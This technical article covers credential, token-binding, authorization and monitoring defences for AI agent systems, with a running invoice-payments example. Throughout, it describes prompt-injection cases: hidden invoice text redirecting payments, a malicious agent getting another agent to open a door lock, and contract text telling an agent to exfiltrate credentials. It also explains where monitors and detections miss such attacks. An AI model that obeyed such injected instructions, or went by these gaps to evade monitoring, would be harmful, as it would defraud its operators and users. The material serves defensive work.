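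Service control policies did work. These are limits that an organisation places on its AWS accounts, and administrators inside those accounts can't remove them. They are available only for accounts grouped in an AWS organisation, and they don't restrict identities in the organisation's management account. Sonrai sells a product that uses these policies, but Agavriloae recommends them too.

AWS provides a button that revokes a role's current sessions. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button applies a policy that denies access to every session that began before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. The extra time covers sessions started before the policy has propagated.

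The button has two drawbacks for agent systems. First, it interrupts every component that uses the role. If all six components of the invoice system share one role, they all lose access until they get new credentials, though AWS also offers ways to block a single session. Second, the button doesn't affect sessions that start later, so an attacker who can still reach a component's metadata service regains access as soon as the service supplies new credentials.

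How long a deleted Google credential keeps working depends on its type. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon describes ten trials for the security vendor Aikido in which researchers deleted an API key and kept sending requests. The key worked for 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16, although Google tells users in its console that a deleted key can no longer make requests. Leon found that deleted service account keys stopped working after about five seconds, which suggests that Google could make API keys stop faster too. Google closed the report as "won't fix", and Leon advises customers to assume that a deleted API key works for another 30 minutes.

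Revocation can take several minutes to take effect, and a short-lived token may expire before then. For example, if a ten-minute token has four minutes left and revocation takes five, the token expires a minute before the revocation takes effect.

### Secrets, certificates and federated credentials

The type of credential affects how easily someone can steal it and how much work it takes to replace. Besides a secret or a certificate, a component can use a federated credential, which is a short-lived token from the platform it runs on. Another identity provider that trusts the platform accepts this token and issues an access token in return. For example, the memory store uses its Kubernetes token to get access to cloud storage.

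| | Secret | Certificate | Federated credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the component stores | The secret | A private key | A short-lived token from its platform |
| What it sends to the identity provider | The secret | The certificate and a signature | The platform's token |
| How to replace it | Create a new secret and distribute it | Issue a new certificate for the same name | The platform replaces the token automatically |
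| Typical weakness | Copies in files and logs | A private key that is easy to copy | A trust rule that admits too many callers |

In *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, Campbell, Bradley and colleagues describe certificates as more secure than shared secrets. If the identity provider trusts the authority that issues the certificates, a component can switch to a new certificate with the same name without anyone updating the component's record, which makes daily replacement practical. A company gets little of this benefit if it leaves the same private key in a configuration file for ten years.

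AWS recommends federation over long-lived user keys for purpose-built software. Its weak point is the rule that decides which outside identities to trust. A review by Scott Piper of the security company Wiz, summarised in the newsletter tl;dr sec, describes a rule that accidentally lets any GitHub user's automated job take on a company's AWS role. In the invoice system, a rule that trusted every ServiceAccount in the cluster would let the code sandbox use the memory store's access to cloud storage.

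Short-lived credentials also make components depend more on the service that issues them. If the identity provider goes down at a random point in a one-hour token's life, the component has 30 minutes left on average, while a component with a static key can continue. AWS says its token service can still authenticate identities during some network failures between regions, but that the effect on customers depends on the failure.

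### Binding a token with mutual TLS

Campbell and colleagues' standard, also known as RFC 8705, lets an identity provider issue a token that works only with a particular certificate:

1. The payments agent connects to the identity provider by mutual TLS.
2. The identity provider issues an access token that contains a hash of the certificate. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice no two certificates produce the same one.
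3. The agent connects to the accounting tool server by mutual TLS, using the same certificate, and presents the token.
4. The tool server computes the hash of the certificate on that connection and compares it with the hash in the token. If they differ, the tool server must refuse the request.

The payments agent's decoded token would gain one field:

```json
"cnf": { "x5t#S256": "bwcK0esc3ACC3DB2Y5_lESsXE8o9ltc05O89jdN-dg2" }
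```

The identity provider's signature covers the certificate hash in the token, so a thief can't replace it with the hash of another certificate. Somebody who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key. For the same reason, an attacker who controls the memory store and receives the payments agent's tokens there can't use them at the accounting tool server, even if that server doesn't check the audience.

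Binding tokens to certificates complicates deployment. The tool server has to request a certificate during connection setup, before it receives a token, so it can't use the token to determine whether one is required. When a component replaces its certificate, the certificate's hash changes, so the component also needs new tokens. If a gateway ends the agent's TLS connection and opens its own to the tool server, the tool server receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's.

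### Binding a token with DPoP

The other standard, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449), puts the proof inside the request, so it does not depend on the TLS connection. Fett, Campbell and colleagues designed it for situations where mutual TLS is unavailable or inconvenient.

The payments agent creates a pair of keys and uses the private key to sign its token request. The identity provider then binds the token to the public key. Each time the agent uses the token, it attaches a new signed statement, called a proof, that contains:

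- the method and address of the request
- the time
- an identifier that no other proof uses
- a hash of the access token
- a nonce, if the server has asked for one, which is a value the agent could not have predicted

The tool server checks that the proof was signed with the key bound to the token and that the proof's other details match the request. A proof made for the accounting tool server therefore doesn't work at the memory store or with a different token.

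The DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body, which would normally contain a payment's amount and bank account number. DPoP relies on TLS to protect those. If an attacker somehow captured both a token and a fresh proof, they could try resending them with a different account number. The tool server can prevent this by accepting only recent proofs and storing their identifiers so it can reject reused ones.

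Fett and colleagues consider binding more robust than audience checks, which many organisations have found too cumbersome to set up. The two controls catch different mistakes. If the payments agent sends its own token to the wrong service, the agent can supply a valid proof for that service, so only an audience check would make the service refuse the token.

Bound tokens might have stopped the thefts from Drift's customers, because the attackers used copied tokens. But the attackers had also been inside Drift's AWS environment, and if Drift had stored the private keys with the tokens, they could have taken both. A key in hardware or in a separate signing service is much harder to copy.

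### Google's Agent Identity

Google's Agent Identity combines most of these measures. Google Cloud gives each deployed agent its own SPIFFE identity and a certificate valid for 24 hours, which it replaces automatically. Developers can't create long-lived keys for the identity. To use a Google Cloud service, the agent requests an access token bound to its certificate.

By default, Google rejects that token if it comes from outside the environment where the agent runs. The sender gets an error message that the requirements of Context-Aware Access, Google's system for enforcing such conditions, "are not met".

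Agent Gateway would break a binding that relied on mutual TLS alone, because the agent's TLS connection ends there. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* explains how DPoP covers the remaining part of the route:

1. When the customer deploys the agent, Google creates a key pair for it and puts an encrypted DPoP proof in the agent's certificate-bound token.
2. The agent connects to the gateway by mutual TLS. Google checks that the token matches the certificate, and the gateway checks that the agent may use the requested resource.
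3. The gateway obtains a second DPoP proof for that resource and passes it on with the request.
4. Google verifies that the same private key produced both proofs, then allows the request.

In standard DPoP, the client signs each proof itself. Here Google manages the key and the gateway obtains the second proof, so the customer must trust the gateway as well as the agent.

In attacks on Vertex AI, researchers from XM Cyber and Unit 42 took tokens from service agents. If the AI agents had used Agent Identity's bound tokens, copies should have failed on the researchers' own computers. The malicious code could still have made requests from inside the agent, but only within the agent's own permissions.

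Customers can turn the protection off with one setting when they create an agent, for example so that several agents can share a token. Google Cloud strongly discourages this because it makes stolen tokens usable again. A company should check for the setting in every deployment, since a developer might add it to fix an error and forget to remove it.

The binding also applies only to tokens for Google Cloud. If the accounting software belongs to another company and accepts only an API key, the agent can get that key from a vault that Google provides, but an attacker who copies the key from the agent can use it anywhere. When customers combine Agent Identity with Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for business agents, the gateway can decrypt a user's credentials after the request has left the agent, so the agent never has a usable copy.

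### Misuse from inside the component

Binding proves that a request comes from something that can use the private key. Malicious code inside the payments agent can use that key just as the agent does. Some systems prevent programs from copying a private key but still let them ask for signatures, so the malicious code can ask for them too. Fett and colleagues discuss this problem for browser applications and conclude that DPoP most likely can't prevent it, and that developers have to keep malicious code out.

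The malicious code can also sign proofs with future timestamps and send them to the attacker along with the token. The attacker can then use them from another computer until the token expires. A server can prevent this by requiring a fresh nonce in each proof. Without a nonce, a short token lifetime still limits the damage, because each proof works only with the token it was made for.

Binding does help a company end this kind of attack. If the attacker has no usable copy of the credential outside the payments agent, the company can stop the misuse by shutting down the agent, without waiting for a token to expire or a revocation to spread. An attacker who had copied a bearer token could continue from another computer.

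A prompt injection can work without malicious code or a copied token. When the payments agent acts on a false bank account number, it sends the request from its normal environment, with a token that is minutes old and correctly bound to its certificate.

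## Is a service account enough for an agent that can be manipulated?

When the payments agent sends money to a false bank account number, its request passes every check at the accounting tool server because the request really did come from that agent.

An attacker can manipulate the agent with false data, such as a wrong account number in an otherwise normal invoice. They can also give it new instructions, such as a hidden line telling it to pay an "outstanding balance" as well. Neither method requires a credential, so controls that protect credentials don't help.

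| Control | Against a thief with a copied token | Against a manipulated payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and short lifetimes | Cut off the thief's access sooner | No help, because the agent gets each new credential |
| Token binding | Stops the thief from using the token elsewhere | No help, because the agent has the private key |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the thief to matching purchase orders and scheduling payments | The same limit |
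| Rules on amounts and payees | Block payments that break the rules | The same block |

Narrow permissions prevent the manipulated agent from adding suppliers or exporting the ledger. But an administrator can't remove its permission to schedule payments, because that is its job. That permission also doesn't determine whether a payment is going to the right account.

Specialists disagree about what to add. Some would apply existing identity standards properly, some want a new kind of identity for agents, and others would authorize each action separately.

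### The case for existing standards

In its August 2026 post on early agent deployments, NIST argues that many of the identity problems are decades old. People share credentials with agents, leave long-lived keys in files and grant overly broad access. NIST drew these topics partly from public comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, and NCCoE has since summarised those comments on its project site. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. Agents working for a user would rely on delegated authority.

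Intrusions support this advice. The attackers in the Drift case used copied tokens. The companies in the surveys that run agents on shared keys haven't yet tried the standards that critics call inadequate. The Digital Chamber, a blockchain trade association, also told NIST to build from existing standards, though companies that already use those standards have an interest in keeping them.

NIST doesn't consider the standards finished. It points to three extensions that would make authorization more specific:

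- Rich Authorization Requests let a token describe exactly what it permits, for example one payment of a stated amount to a stated account.
- Transaction Tokens, still in development, carry the context of the original request through a chain of calls, so that permissions can narrow at each step.
- AuthZEN gives components a standard way to ask a separate policy service for a decision.

With these extensions, the invoice company could replace a general permission to schedule payments with one token per payment. But the payments agent would supply the account number when it requested the token. If an attacker had manipulated the agent into supplying the attacker's account number, the identity provider would issue a token for that payment unless it checked the number against another record.

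The concept paper leaves this problem open. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and which controls could limit the damage after a prompt injection. They also propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that policies can account for the source. In October, NIST followed its August post with one on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

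Several readers objected in the comments on the August post. One wrote that permissions control "the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Another pointed out that once a company has authorized an agent, the agent can switch tools, delegate work or find a different route to its goal. Each step may be valid even though the task no longer matches what the company approved. Some of the commenters were promoting their own products, but the payments agent shows that the objection is sound.

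### The case for a new kind of identity

Otsuka and colleagues argue that extending human identity systems to agents will not work. A person has one body and a continuous life, and the law can hold them responsible. An agent has no legal standing, anyone with its model's weights can run many copies at once, and the same input can produce different outputs.

They also distinguish four things that people call an agent's identity: the trained model, the configuration (including the instructions and tools its developer gave it), the running process, and the authority that somebody delegated to it. The payments agent's service account covers the running process at most. If a developer replaces the model or rewrites the instructions, the account stays the same.

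Otsuka and colleagues evaluated ten standards, regulations and guidelines against the needs of agents. They rated only SPIFFE and related IETF work as ready for production. They rated five others, including OAuth, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, as "partial". They thought the NIST concept paper was sound in direction but lacked implementation guidance.

A fuller identity for the payments agent might include its model version, a hash of its instructions, its running process and the clerk it acts for. The tool server could then refuse the agent's requests if somebody had changed its instructions without approval. If one model version turned out to be faulty, an investigator could find every payment the agent had made with it.

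But a fuller identity would not stop the false invoice, because hidden text in an invoice changes neither the model's weights nor the developer's instructions. The version and the hash would still match. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying an agent's intent among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes, and they call for basic research.

*SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a different weakness, the lack of a lasting identity for an agent that runs for months or years. During that time, a company may replace the agent's credentials, the software it connects through and the environment it runs in. If the company's records identify the agent by one of these, the agent can appear to be a different one after the change, and a successful login can be recorded under the wrong name.

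SoulAuth gives each long-lived agent, and each person, a permanent identity record separate from their accounts, credentials and sessions. Past events stay attached to the identity recorded at the time, even if somebody later edits the agent's profile. An agent that exists for only one request may not need such a record.

Otsuka and colleagues worry that a configuration change can alter an agent's behaviour after a company has approved it, whereas SoulAuth keeps the agent's identity the same through such changes. A company would probably want both a permanent name for the agent and a version number beside each action in the log.

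Wang and colleagues do not present SoulAuth as a defence against manipulation. They separate identity and authentication from authority, and leave permissions and delegation to other systems. Their published software only partly meets the design. One remaining gap is in tying past events to the permanent identity, which is a main reason for having one.

### The case for authorizing each action

The remaining approach is to check each action just before it happens. David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies, who commented on NIST's post, argues that a system should establish authority for each consequential action and refuse to act when it can't. In a related legal analysis, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) consider it a particular challenge under the EU's AI Act to limit an agent's privileges outside the model. They advise providers to start by listing everything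 an agent can do to other systems, which data it moves and whom it affects. One common type of agent they describe reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payments.

Two systems published in 2026, aiAuthZ and SEAgent, check each action. aiAuthZ bases its decisions mainly on who made the request, while SEAgent bases them on where the data came from.

### aiAuthZ

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent. The agent has no credentials for that machine, so a manipulated agent can't rewrite the rules. A tool call goes through four steps:

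1. The user's software signs each message with the user's secret key. The signature also covers the session, the time and a random value that the gateway accepts only once.
2. The gateway verifies the signature and records who sent the message.
3. When the agent wants to use a tool, it sends the request to the gateway with the identifier of the latest verified message.
4. The gateway checks whether that user's role may use the tool, whether details such as file paths and recipients are acceptable, and whether the tool has reached its rate limit. By default, it refuses any tool that the policy doesn't mention.

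The gateway relies on the signature, so attributing text in a document to the company's owner has no effect.

Kodathala tested the gateway on eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had live email, files and command-line access. Each of 15 language models faced each attack five times, and Kodathala counted a failure if the model attempted the dangerous action even once. The 14 models that completed the whole set refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous calls got through.

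The gateway was bound to get that perfect result, because the test treated the person asking as someone other than the owner and the policy reserved every dangerous tool for the owner. Kodathala acknowledges this and adds that the benefit is getting the same outcome whichever model a company uses.

A second comparison shows more clearly what identity contributes. On nine cases from the same study, the full policy blocked all nine attacks, but a version that checked only the details of each action blocked four. In the other five, someone posed as the owner to use a tool that the owner was allowed to use. Because that version didn't check who had asked, it had to allow both people or neither. This is evidence against dismissing identity checks altogether. Kodathala wrote simplified versions of rival designs for this comparison, so it measures the value of the designs' parts, not of the rival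 products.

The test closest to the invoice system used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. Kodathala ran 20 combinations of task and attack on each of two models, with the gateway set to approve payments only to known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that the models made on the attacker's behalf, including payments, redirected transfers and password changes. However, no attack had fully succeeded without the gateway either.

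In the banking test, the payee list blocked attacks. Verifying the user's identity made no difference, because the injected instructions ran under the same user's name. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models.

The gateway protects only the tools connected to it. In trials with two agent programs that still had their own file, web and command-line tools, the model used those and never contacted the gateway. In Kodathala's strongest remedy, the gateway resembles the NCSC's proxy but adds credentials only to requests it has approved. For the invoice company, this means nothing outside the gateway should hold a credential for the accounting software.

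### SEAgent

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every agent and the agents can't change it. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. Software usually can't determine that minimum in advance, so SEAgent uses the path information has taken as a proxy.

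Someone first labels every agent, tool and database with details such as whether a source is trusted and how much harm a tool could do. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of which component called which and what data came back. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its rules, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

In one demonstration, a user installed a web search agent from an outside developer. The agent had hidden instructions to ask another agent, which controlled a smart lock, to open the front door. The search agent had no permission to use the lock, but the lock agent did, and it complied. An identity check at the lock would have found only the lock agent's valid identity. SEAgent blocked the call because the path to the lock began at an unverified agent. Ji and colleagues found that an ordinary search agent could set off the same attack after reading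 a malicious web page.

On AgentDojo, hidden instructions succeeded in 39% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, a similar benchmark. There is less evidence on attacks between agents, since Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for these and relied on the door demonstration. Their speed tests with several agents ran without labels or enforced rules.

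The results also depend on correct labels. Ji and colleagues had a language model suggest labels for 80 tools in one benchmark and 74 in the other, then had people check them. The labels don't change while the system runs, so if an attacker corrupts a trusted database, the database keeps its trusted label.

SEAgent's standard rules would stop the invoice system from working. The memory store contains figures copied from strangers' invoices, so an honest administrator would label it untrusted. Once an agent has read from an untrusted database, one standard rule blocks it from calling any tool that could do more than minor harm. The payments agent reads from the memory store before each payment, so the rule would block every payment.

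Ji and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem. In one of their tests, both false alarms occurred when an agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but the invoice company can't sensibly label invoices that way. It could change the rule to require a clerk's confirmation for each payment, or write a more specific rule about account numbers.

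### Delay and policy writing

Neither system's checks would noticeably slow the invoice system, because they are short compared with a language model call, which took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds in Kodathala's tests. Writing and maintaining the rules takes far more effort than running the checks.

| | aiAuthZ | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Main basis for a decision | The verified user, the tool and the details of the action | The path that the data took to reach the tool |
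| Delay per check | At most 0.03 milliseconds, plus the trip to the gateway | About 3 to 6 milliseconds |
| Other delay | None reported | About 1 to 4 seconds on short tasks with the memory component |
| What people must write | Roles, permitted tools, limits on recipients and other details, rate limits | Labels for every agent, tool and database, and rules for risky paths |
| When no rule applies | Refuses | Allows |

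SEAgent's memory component selects which earlier messages and results an agent receives in the next round, so that SEAgent can still trace where they came from. Its overhead is lower in long conversations because sending the model a shorter history saves time.

Because the two systems have different defaults, a rule that an administrator forgets in aiAuthZ may cause a legitimate payment to fail, which somebody will soon notice, while one forgotten in SEAgent may let an attack succeed without anyone noticing.

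A payee list also needs maintenance. A company with 400 suppliers that gains five a month would start with 400 entries, then confirm about one new account a week, plus any changes to existing ones. A person has to confirm these using a phone number or contract that didn't come from the invoice.

### When the request is within the user's rights

Delegated authority doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a clerk may approve payments of up to €10,000, and an attacker sends a false invoice for €8,000. After the token exchange, the accounting tool server confirms that both the clerk and the payments agent may schedule payments, and that the amount is under the clerk's limit. The money then goes to the attacker, and the log records the valid identities of both the clerk and the agent.

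Kodathala says that verifying the user is decisive only when the attacker is someone other than the user, such as a stranger claiming to be the owner. When injected text makes the agent act under the user's authority, only the rules on details and rates can limit what it does. In this case, aiAuthZ would block the €8,000 payment only if the account was missing from the payee list.

SEAgent could block the payment even though the clerk has the right to make it, because its rules depend on where the data came from, not on the user's rights. But an honest invoice takes the same path through the system as a false one, so SEAgent would treat them the same way. To tell them apart, the company has to compare the account number with its protected supplier record.

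Fixing the agent's plan in advance doesn't remove the need for that comparison. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence that decides which tools an agent will call before it reads any untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker had added text containing a different ID to that message. The agent called the right tools in the right order, but gave access to the attacker. The same attack works with a false bank account number.

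Asking the clerk helps only if the approval page shows information the attacker didn't supply. A page with only the supplier's name, the amount and the account number from the invoice will look normal. A warning that the account number differs from the one used last month gives the clerk a reason to phone the supplier.

The overnight run is harder to protect because there is no clerk to ask. In aiAuthZ, every tool call has to follow a recent signed message, which can come from a designated system identity instead of a person. Honest and false invoices would then all arrive under that one identity, so only the rules on payees, amounts and rates could block a fraudulent payment. An attacker who got a false account onto the payee list could also split a large theft into small payments. Kodathala notes that individually permitted calls can add up to an unwanted outcome, so the company would need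 to limit the total paid to each account as well as the size of each payment.

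## How is misuse detected and stopped?

Narrow permissions, bound tokens and rules on payees do not prevent all misuse, so a company also has to detect attacks in its logs and cut the attacker off, preferably before any money moves.

### Events worth an alert

Six events are rare in a healthy system and common in an attack:

- Someone adds a credential to an application or blueprint. An attacker who does this keeps access after the company replaces the original secret. Outside a planned rotation, it should almost never happen.
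- An application gets a new owner. In Entra, owners can add credentials, so a new secret may soon follow.
- A component signs in from a new place or with a new type of credential. A thief usually sends a copied credential from an address the component has never used. If a blueprint has always authenticated with a managed identity and suddenly uses a secret, somebody has probably added one.
- Someone creates an agent resource and attaches a privileged role to it. Any code in the resource then runs with that role's permissions.
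- One component calls another for the first time.
- An identity reads far more data than usual, as the Drift attackers did when they exported customers' records.

Entra's audit log records changes to the directory, and its sign-in logs record requests for tokens. AWS's log service, CloudTrail, separates management events, such as creating a role, from data events, such as reading a file. Google Cloud similarly separates its Admin Activity logs from its Data Access logs.

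| Event | Entra | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| New credential | Audit log | Management events | Admin Activity |
| New owner | Audit log | No owners; management events show changes to who may assume a role | No owners; Admin Activity shows changes to who may impersonate an account |
| Unusual sign-in | Service principal sign-in log | Management events show who assumed a role and from where | Data Access shows token requests made by impersonation |
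| Privileged role on a new agent resource | Audit log | Management events | Admin Activity |
| First call between components | Sign-in log, if the call needs a new token | Data events | Data Access |
| Bulk reading | Microsoft Graph activity log | Data events | Data Access |

The last two rows of the table are weak because customers have to set up much of the logging themselves. CloudTrail omits data events until a customer turns them on, Google leaves most Data Access logs off by default, and customers have to set up the export of Entra's Graph activity log. Turning the logs on creates another problem, because most of what they record can be routine. In Mitigant's test on AgentCore, Torkura noticed that only a small fraction of the recorded events belonged to the attack and the rest were routine reads.

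Cloud logs also don't record calls between programs the company runs itself. If the accounting tool server is the company's own software, only the server's log or a gateway's log will show who called it.

Elastic, a security software company, offers a ready-made alert for the fourth event called *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*. It is meant to catch an attacker who can create AgentCore resources and attach roles to them. By default, AWS logs the creation of these resources but not their later use, so the creation log entry may be the only trace.

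The rule runs every five minutes, which is longer than Mitigant's whole attack took. It also produces false alarms whenever a deployment tool creates agents legitimately. Elastic suggests filtering out known tools by the software name in the request, but the caller supplies that name, so an attacker can copy it. Filtering by the identity that the deployment tool uses is safer.

### An agent that added a secret to another blueprint

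A single log entry rarely shows enough to judge an event. Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, written for the threat-monitoring company Red Canary, traces one alert through Entra's logs. The data comes from a demonstration in May 2026, not a real intrusion. In the demonstration, an agent called Agent001, created from a development blueprint, added a secret to a production blueprint. It could do this because someone had given it permission to manage the credentials of every blueprint in the tenant.

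The investigation needs three logs:

1. The audit log shows that Agent001 added the secret. But the entry marks Agent001 as "notAgentic", leaves its blueprint blank and gives no network address.
2. The Graph activity log supplies the network address and the permission that allowed the request.
3. The sign-in log confirms that Agent001 is an agent and identifies its blueprint.

The Graph and sign-in entries contain the same token identifier, so an investigator can match them exactly. The audit and Graph entries share no such identifier, so Graeber had to match them by agent and time.

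Graeber warns that this kind of inference is error-prone, and the published entries illustrate the problem. The audit entry is 59 seconds later than the Graph request it supposedly matches. It also contains the production blueprint's ID, while the request's address contains the development blueprint's. Somebody may have mixed up the IDs when preparing the article, or the entries may describe two separate requests. If there were two requests, Agent001 added two secrets and the investigation found only one.

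Graeber would next ask the agent's owner what the agent is for, find out who granted the permission and why, and check whether the network address and software are normal for this agent. Each secret's ID appears in the sign-in log, so an investigator can also search for logins that used the new secret.

If the change was malicious, Graeber advises removing the secret, disabling the agent and removing the permission. That may not be enough if the cause was theft of the development blueprint's own secret, one possibility Graeber suggests. The stolen secret would still work for the blueprint's other agents until the company replaced it too.

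### Why agents are hard to monitor

An ordinary service account usually has one function, runs at set times and makes a few kinds of call from the same addresses. People are less regular, but they keep working hours and can do only a limited amount at once. In *The Agent Identity Problem*, an article for the SANS Institute, Valenzuela argues that agents fit neither pattern. Valenzuela also works at Arctic Wolf, which sells security monitoring.

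An agent may make an unusual call simply because someone asked it an unusual question. Since real attacks are rare, most alerts will be false. Suppose a company's agents carry out 2,000 tasks a day and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them. That produces 20 false alerts a day, or 600 a month. If the detector also catches one real attack that month, 1 alert in 601 is genuine, and staff will probably have stopped reading the alerts before that one arrives.

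Manipulated agents also pass identity checks. In Valenzuela's demonstration, an agent summarises a supplier's contract that contains hidden instructions to collect credentials and send them to a web address. The user gets a normal summary, and the security team gets no alert. A log of outgoing connections would show the new web address, so Valenzuela's description of the logs as spotless can only be true if they leave those connections out. Valenzuela elsewhere lists new destinations as a warning sign, along with requests for an entire database and changes in the usual sequence of calls.

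Valenzuela also recommends honey tokens, which are decoys that no component has a reason to access, so they need no baseline. An agent searching a shared folder might innocently open a file containing a decoy key, so an attempt to log in with the key is stronger evidence of misuse than a read of the file.

### What separate identities and linked records restore

Giving each component its own identity restores some of the regularity that agents lack. With six accounts, the invoice system has 21 pairs of components that it never uses. A call between any of those pairs is wrong whatever prompted it, so the company can set an alert for it without first studying normal behaviour.

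Separate accounts also make misuse easier to detect, because each has a narrower range of normal activity than the whole system. The code sandbox's account only reads line items, so 5,000 reads in a minute would stand out in its log but might go unnoticed in a shared account's log.

When an agent acts for a person, an investigator needs to identify both. Graeber tested this with an agent that sent a suspicious email on behalf of a user. Microsoft's mail log recorded the agent and the user in the same entry, along with token and request identifiers that matched an entry in the Graph log. An investigator would need the Graph entry to get the sender's real IP address, because the address in the mail log belonged to Microsoft's infrastructure.

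Entra has no field that states outright whose authority an agent used. Graeber worked out how to tell from the sign-in logs:

| How the agent acted | Log with the sign-in | Distinguishing detail |
|---|---|---|
| On its own authority | Service principal sign-ins | The entry identifies the caller as an agent |
| Through its agent user | Non-interactive user sign-ins | The subject is an agent user |
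| For a person | Non-interactive user sign-ins | The caller is an agent but the subject is not |

A monitoring rule that reads only the service principal log would therefore miss two of the three.

### Microsoft's risk detections for agents

Entra ID Protection, Microsoft's service for spotting compromised accounts, has six detections for agents. According to Microsoft, the service learns each agent's normal activity and flags access to unfamiliar resources, a spike in sign-ins, and failed attempts to reach resources the agent isn't authorised to use. The other three detections cover sign-ins on behalf of a user already considered risky, activity that matches known attacks, and agents an administrator has marked as compromised.

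In July 2026, Datadog Security Labs doubted that these features were fully working, because Microsoft's documentation called all of them "offline". Datadog probably misread the word, which Microsoft uses for detections it calculates after a sign-in instead of during it. Offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for real-time detections.

The product was also changing. Microsoft's *MC1395007* (2026), a notice to administrators, scheduled agent protection to be added to two of its subscription packages from early July to early August. On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of "dynamic agent risk", a continuously updated view of each agent's risk that appears in several of its security products. To the extent that it relies on the six offline detections, it can't be faster than they are.

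The detections can be delayed by up to two days, so an attack that takes minutes may be over before they appear. They are more useful against an intruder who stays for weeks. They would not catch the false invoice, because the payments agent signs in at its normal rate to the service it always uses.

A detection leads to a block only if the company also has a Conditional Access policy that acts on it. Microsoft provides a policy template that blocks high-risk agents. According to AdminDroid, which publishes guides to Microsoft 365 administration, the template starts in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked, and it doesn't cover agent users until an administrator adds them (AdminDroid). Once the policy is active, an administrator can block an agent by marking it as compromised, which raises its risk to high.

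### An incident in the invoice system

A hypothetical incident illustrates the order in which to respond. The invoice system has six accounts, each with its own client secret, and its access tokens last ten minutes. Payments scheduled overnight leave the bank at 09:00.

At 02:10, the accounting tool server refuses a request from the document reader to schedule a payment. The document reader should never call the tool server, so the refusal sets off an alert.

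By 02:20, the engineer on call has contained the identity by disabling the document reader's account, which stops the identity provider from issuing it new tokens. The engineer also pauses the orchestrator, asks the bank to hold the 09:00 payments, and cuts the document reader's container off from the network but keeps it because its files may show what happened. If the document reader shared a blueprint credential with other agents, the engineer would have to disable the blueprint instead.

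The engineer then deals with the tokens that are still valid. The last access token issued before 02:20 expires by 02:30, but the mailbox belongs to a separate service with a longer session, so the engineer revokes that session in the mail service. Revocation can take time to take effect, so the engineer keeps sending a harmless request with the old session until the mail service refuses it.

At 03:00, the engineer searches the audit log for added credentials. A developer's account added a second secret to the document reader two days ago, while the developer was asleep. The engineer disables the developer's account before removing the secret, because otherwise the attacker could use the account to add another. The engineer then checks what else the account did, including adding owners, granting permissions and creating agents. The sign-in log shows that every login with the second secret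 came from an unfamiliar address, which gives the team a start time for the intrusion.

From 04:00 to 07:00, the team replaces secrets that the document reader could read. The attacker had access to the invoice mailbox, where the team finds the password for a supplier's portal and an API key that a contractor had emailed. The team cancels both with the companies that issued them and replaces the document reader's original secret. Doing this earlier would have been risky because the portal sends password reset links to the invoice mailbox, and the attacker could have followed one until 02:30.

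From 07:00 to 11:00, the team looks for anything the intruder changed. The memory store's log lists 180 records saved by the document reader's account since the intrusion began. The team compares each bank account number in those records with the company's protected supplier record and finds three that differ. A payment to one of those accounts left the previous morning, so somebody phones the bank. On AgentCore, the logs would not show the text of each record, and the team would have to compare the store with a backup. The developer's account could also update agents, so the team checks every agent's code, instructions and tools against the last approved version.

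At 11:00, the team deploys a clean copy of the document reader with its new secret and repeats the tests of forbidden calls. A clerk approves each payment in the first batch, and by the afternoon the system is running normally. If hidden text in an invoice had caused the incident, the team would also have had to remove that invoice from the queue, because the orchestrator would otherwise have sent it back to the document reader.

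An alert on added credentials would have started all this two days earlier, before the first false record.

### Rotating the secret and doing nothing else

Suppose that at 02:20 the engineer replaces the document reader's secret and does nothing else. The attacker never used that secret and may not notice. The second secret, the portal password and the contractor's API key still work, and the developer's account can add a third secret. At 09:00, the bank sends the payments with false account numbers, because replacing a secret doesn't correct a record in the memory store.

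Rotating the secret would work no better against an attacker running code inside the document reader. It might also make the investigation harder, because restarting the container to load the new secret can erase the evidence of how the attacker got in.

A company that finds a stolen secret should disable it immediately, but issue the replacement only after shutting the attacker out of the component and every account that can add credentials to it.
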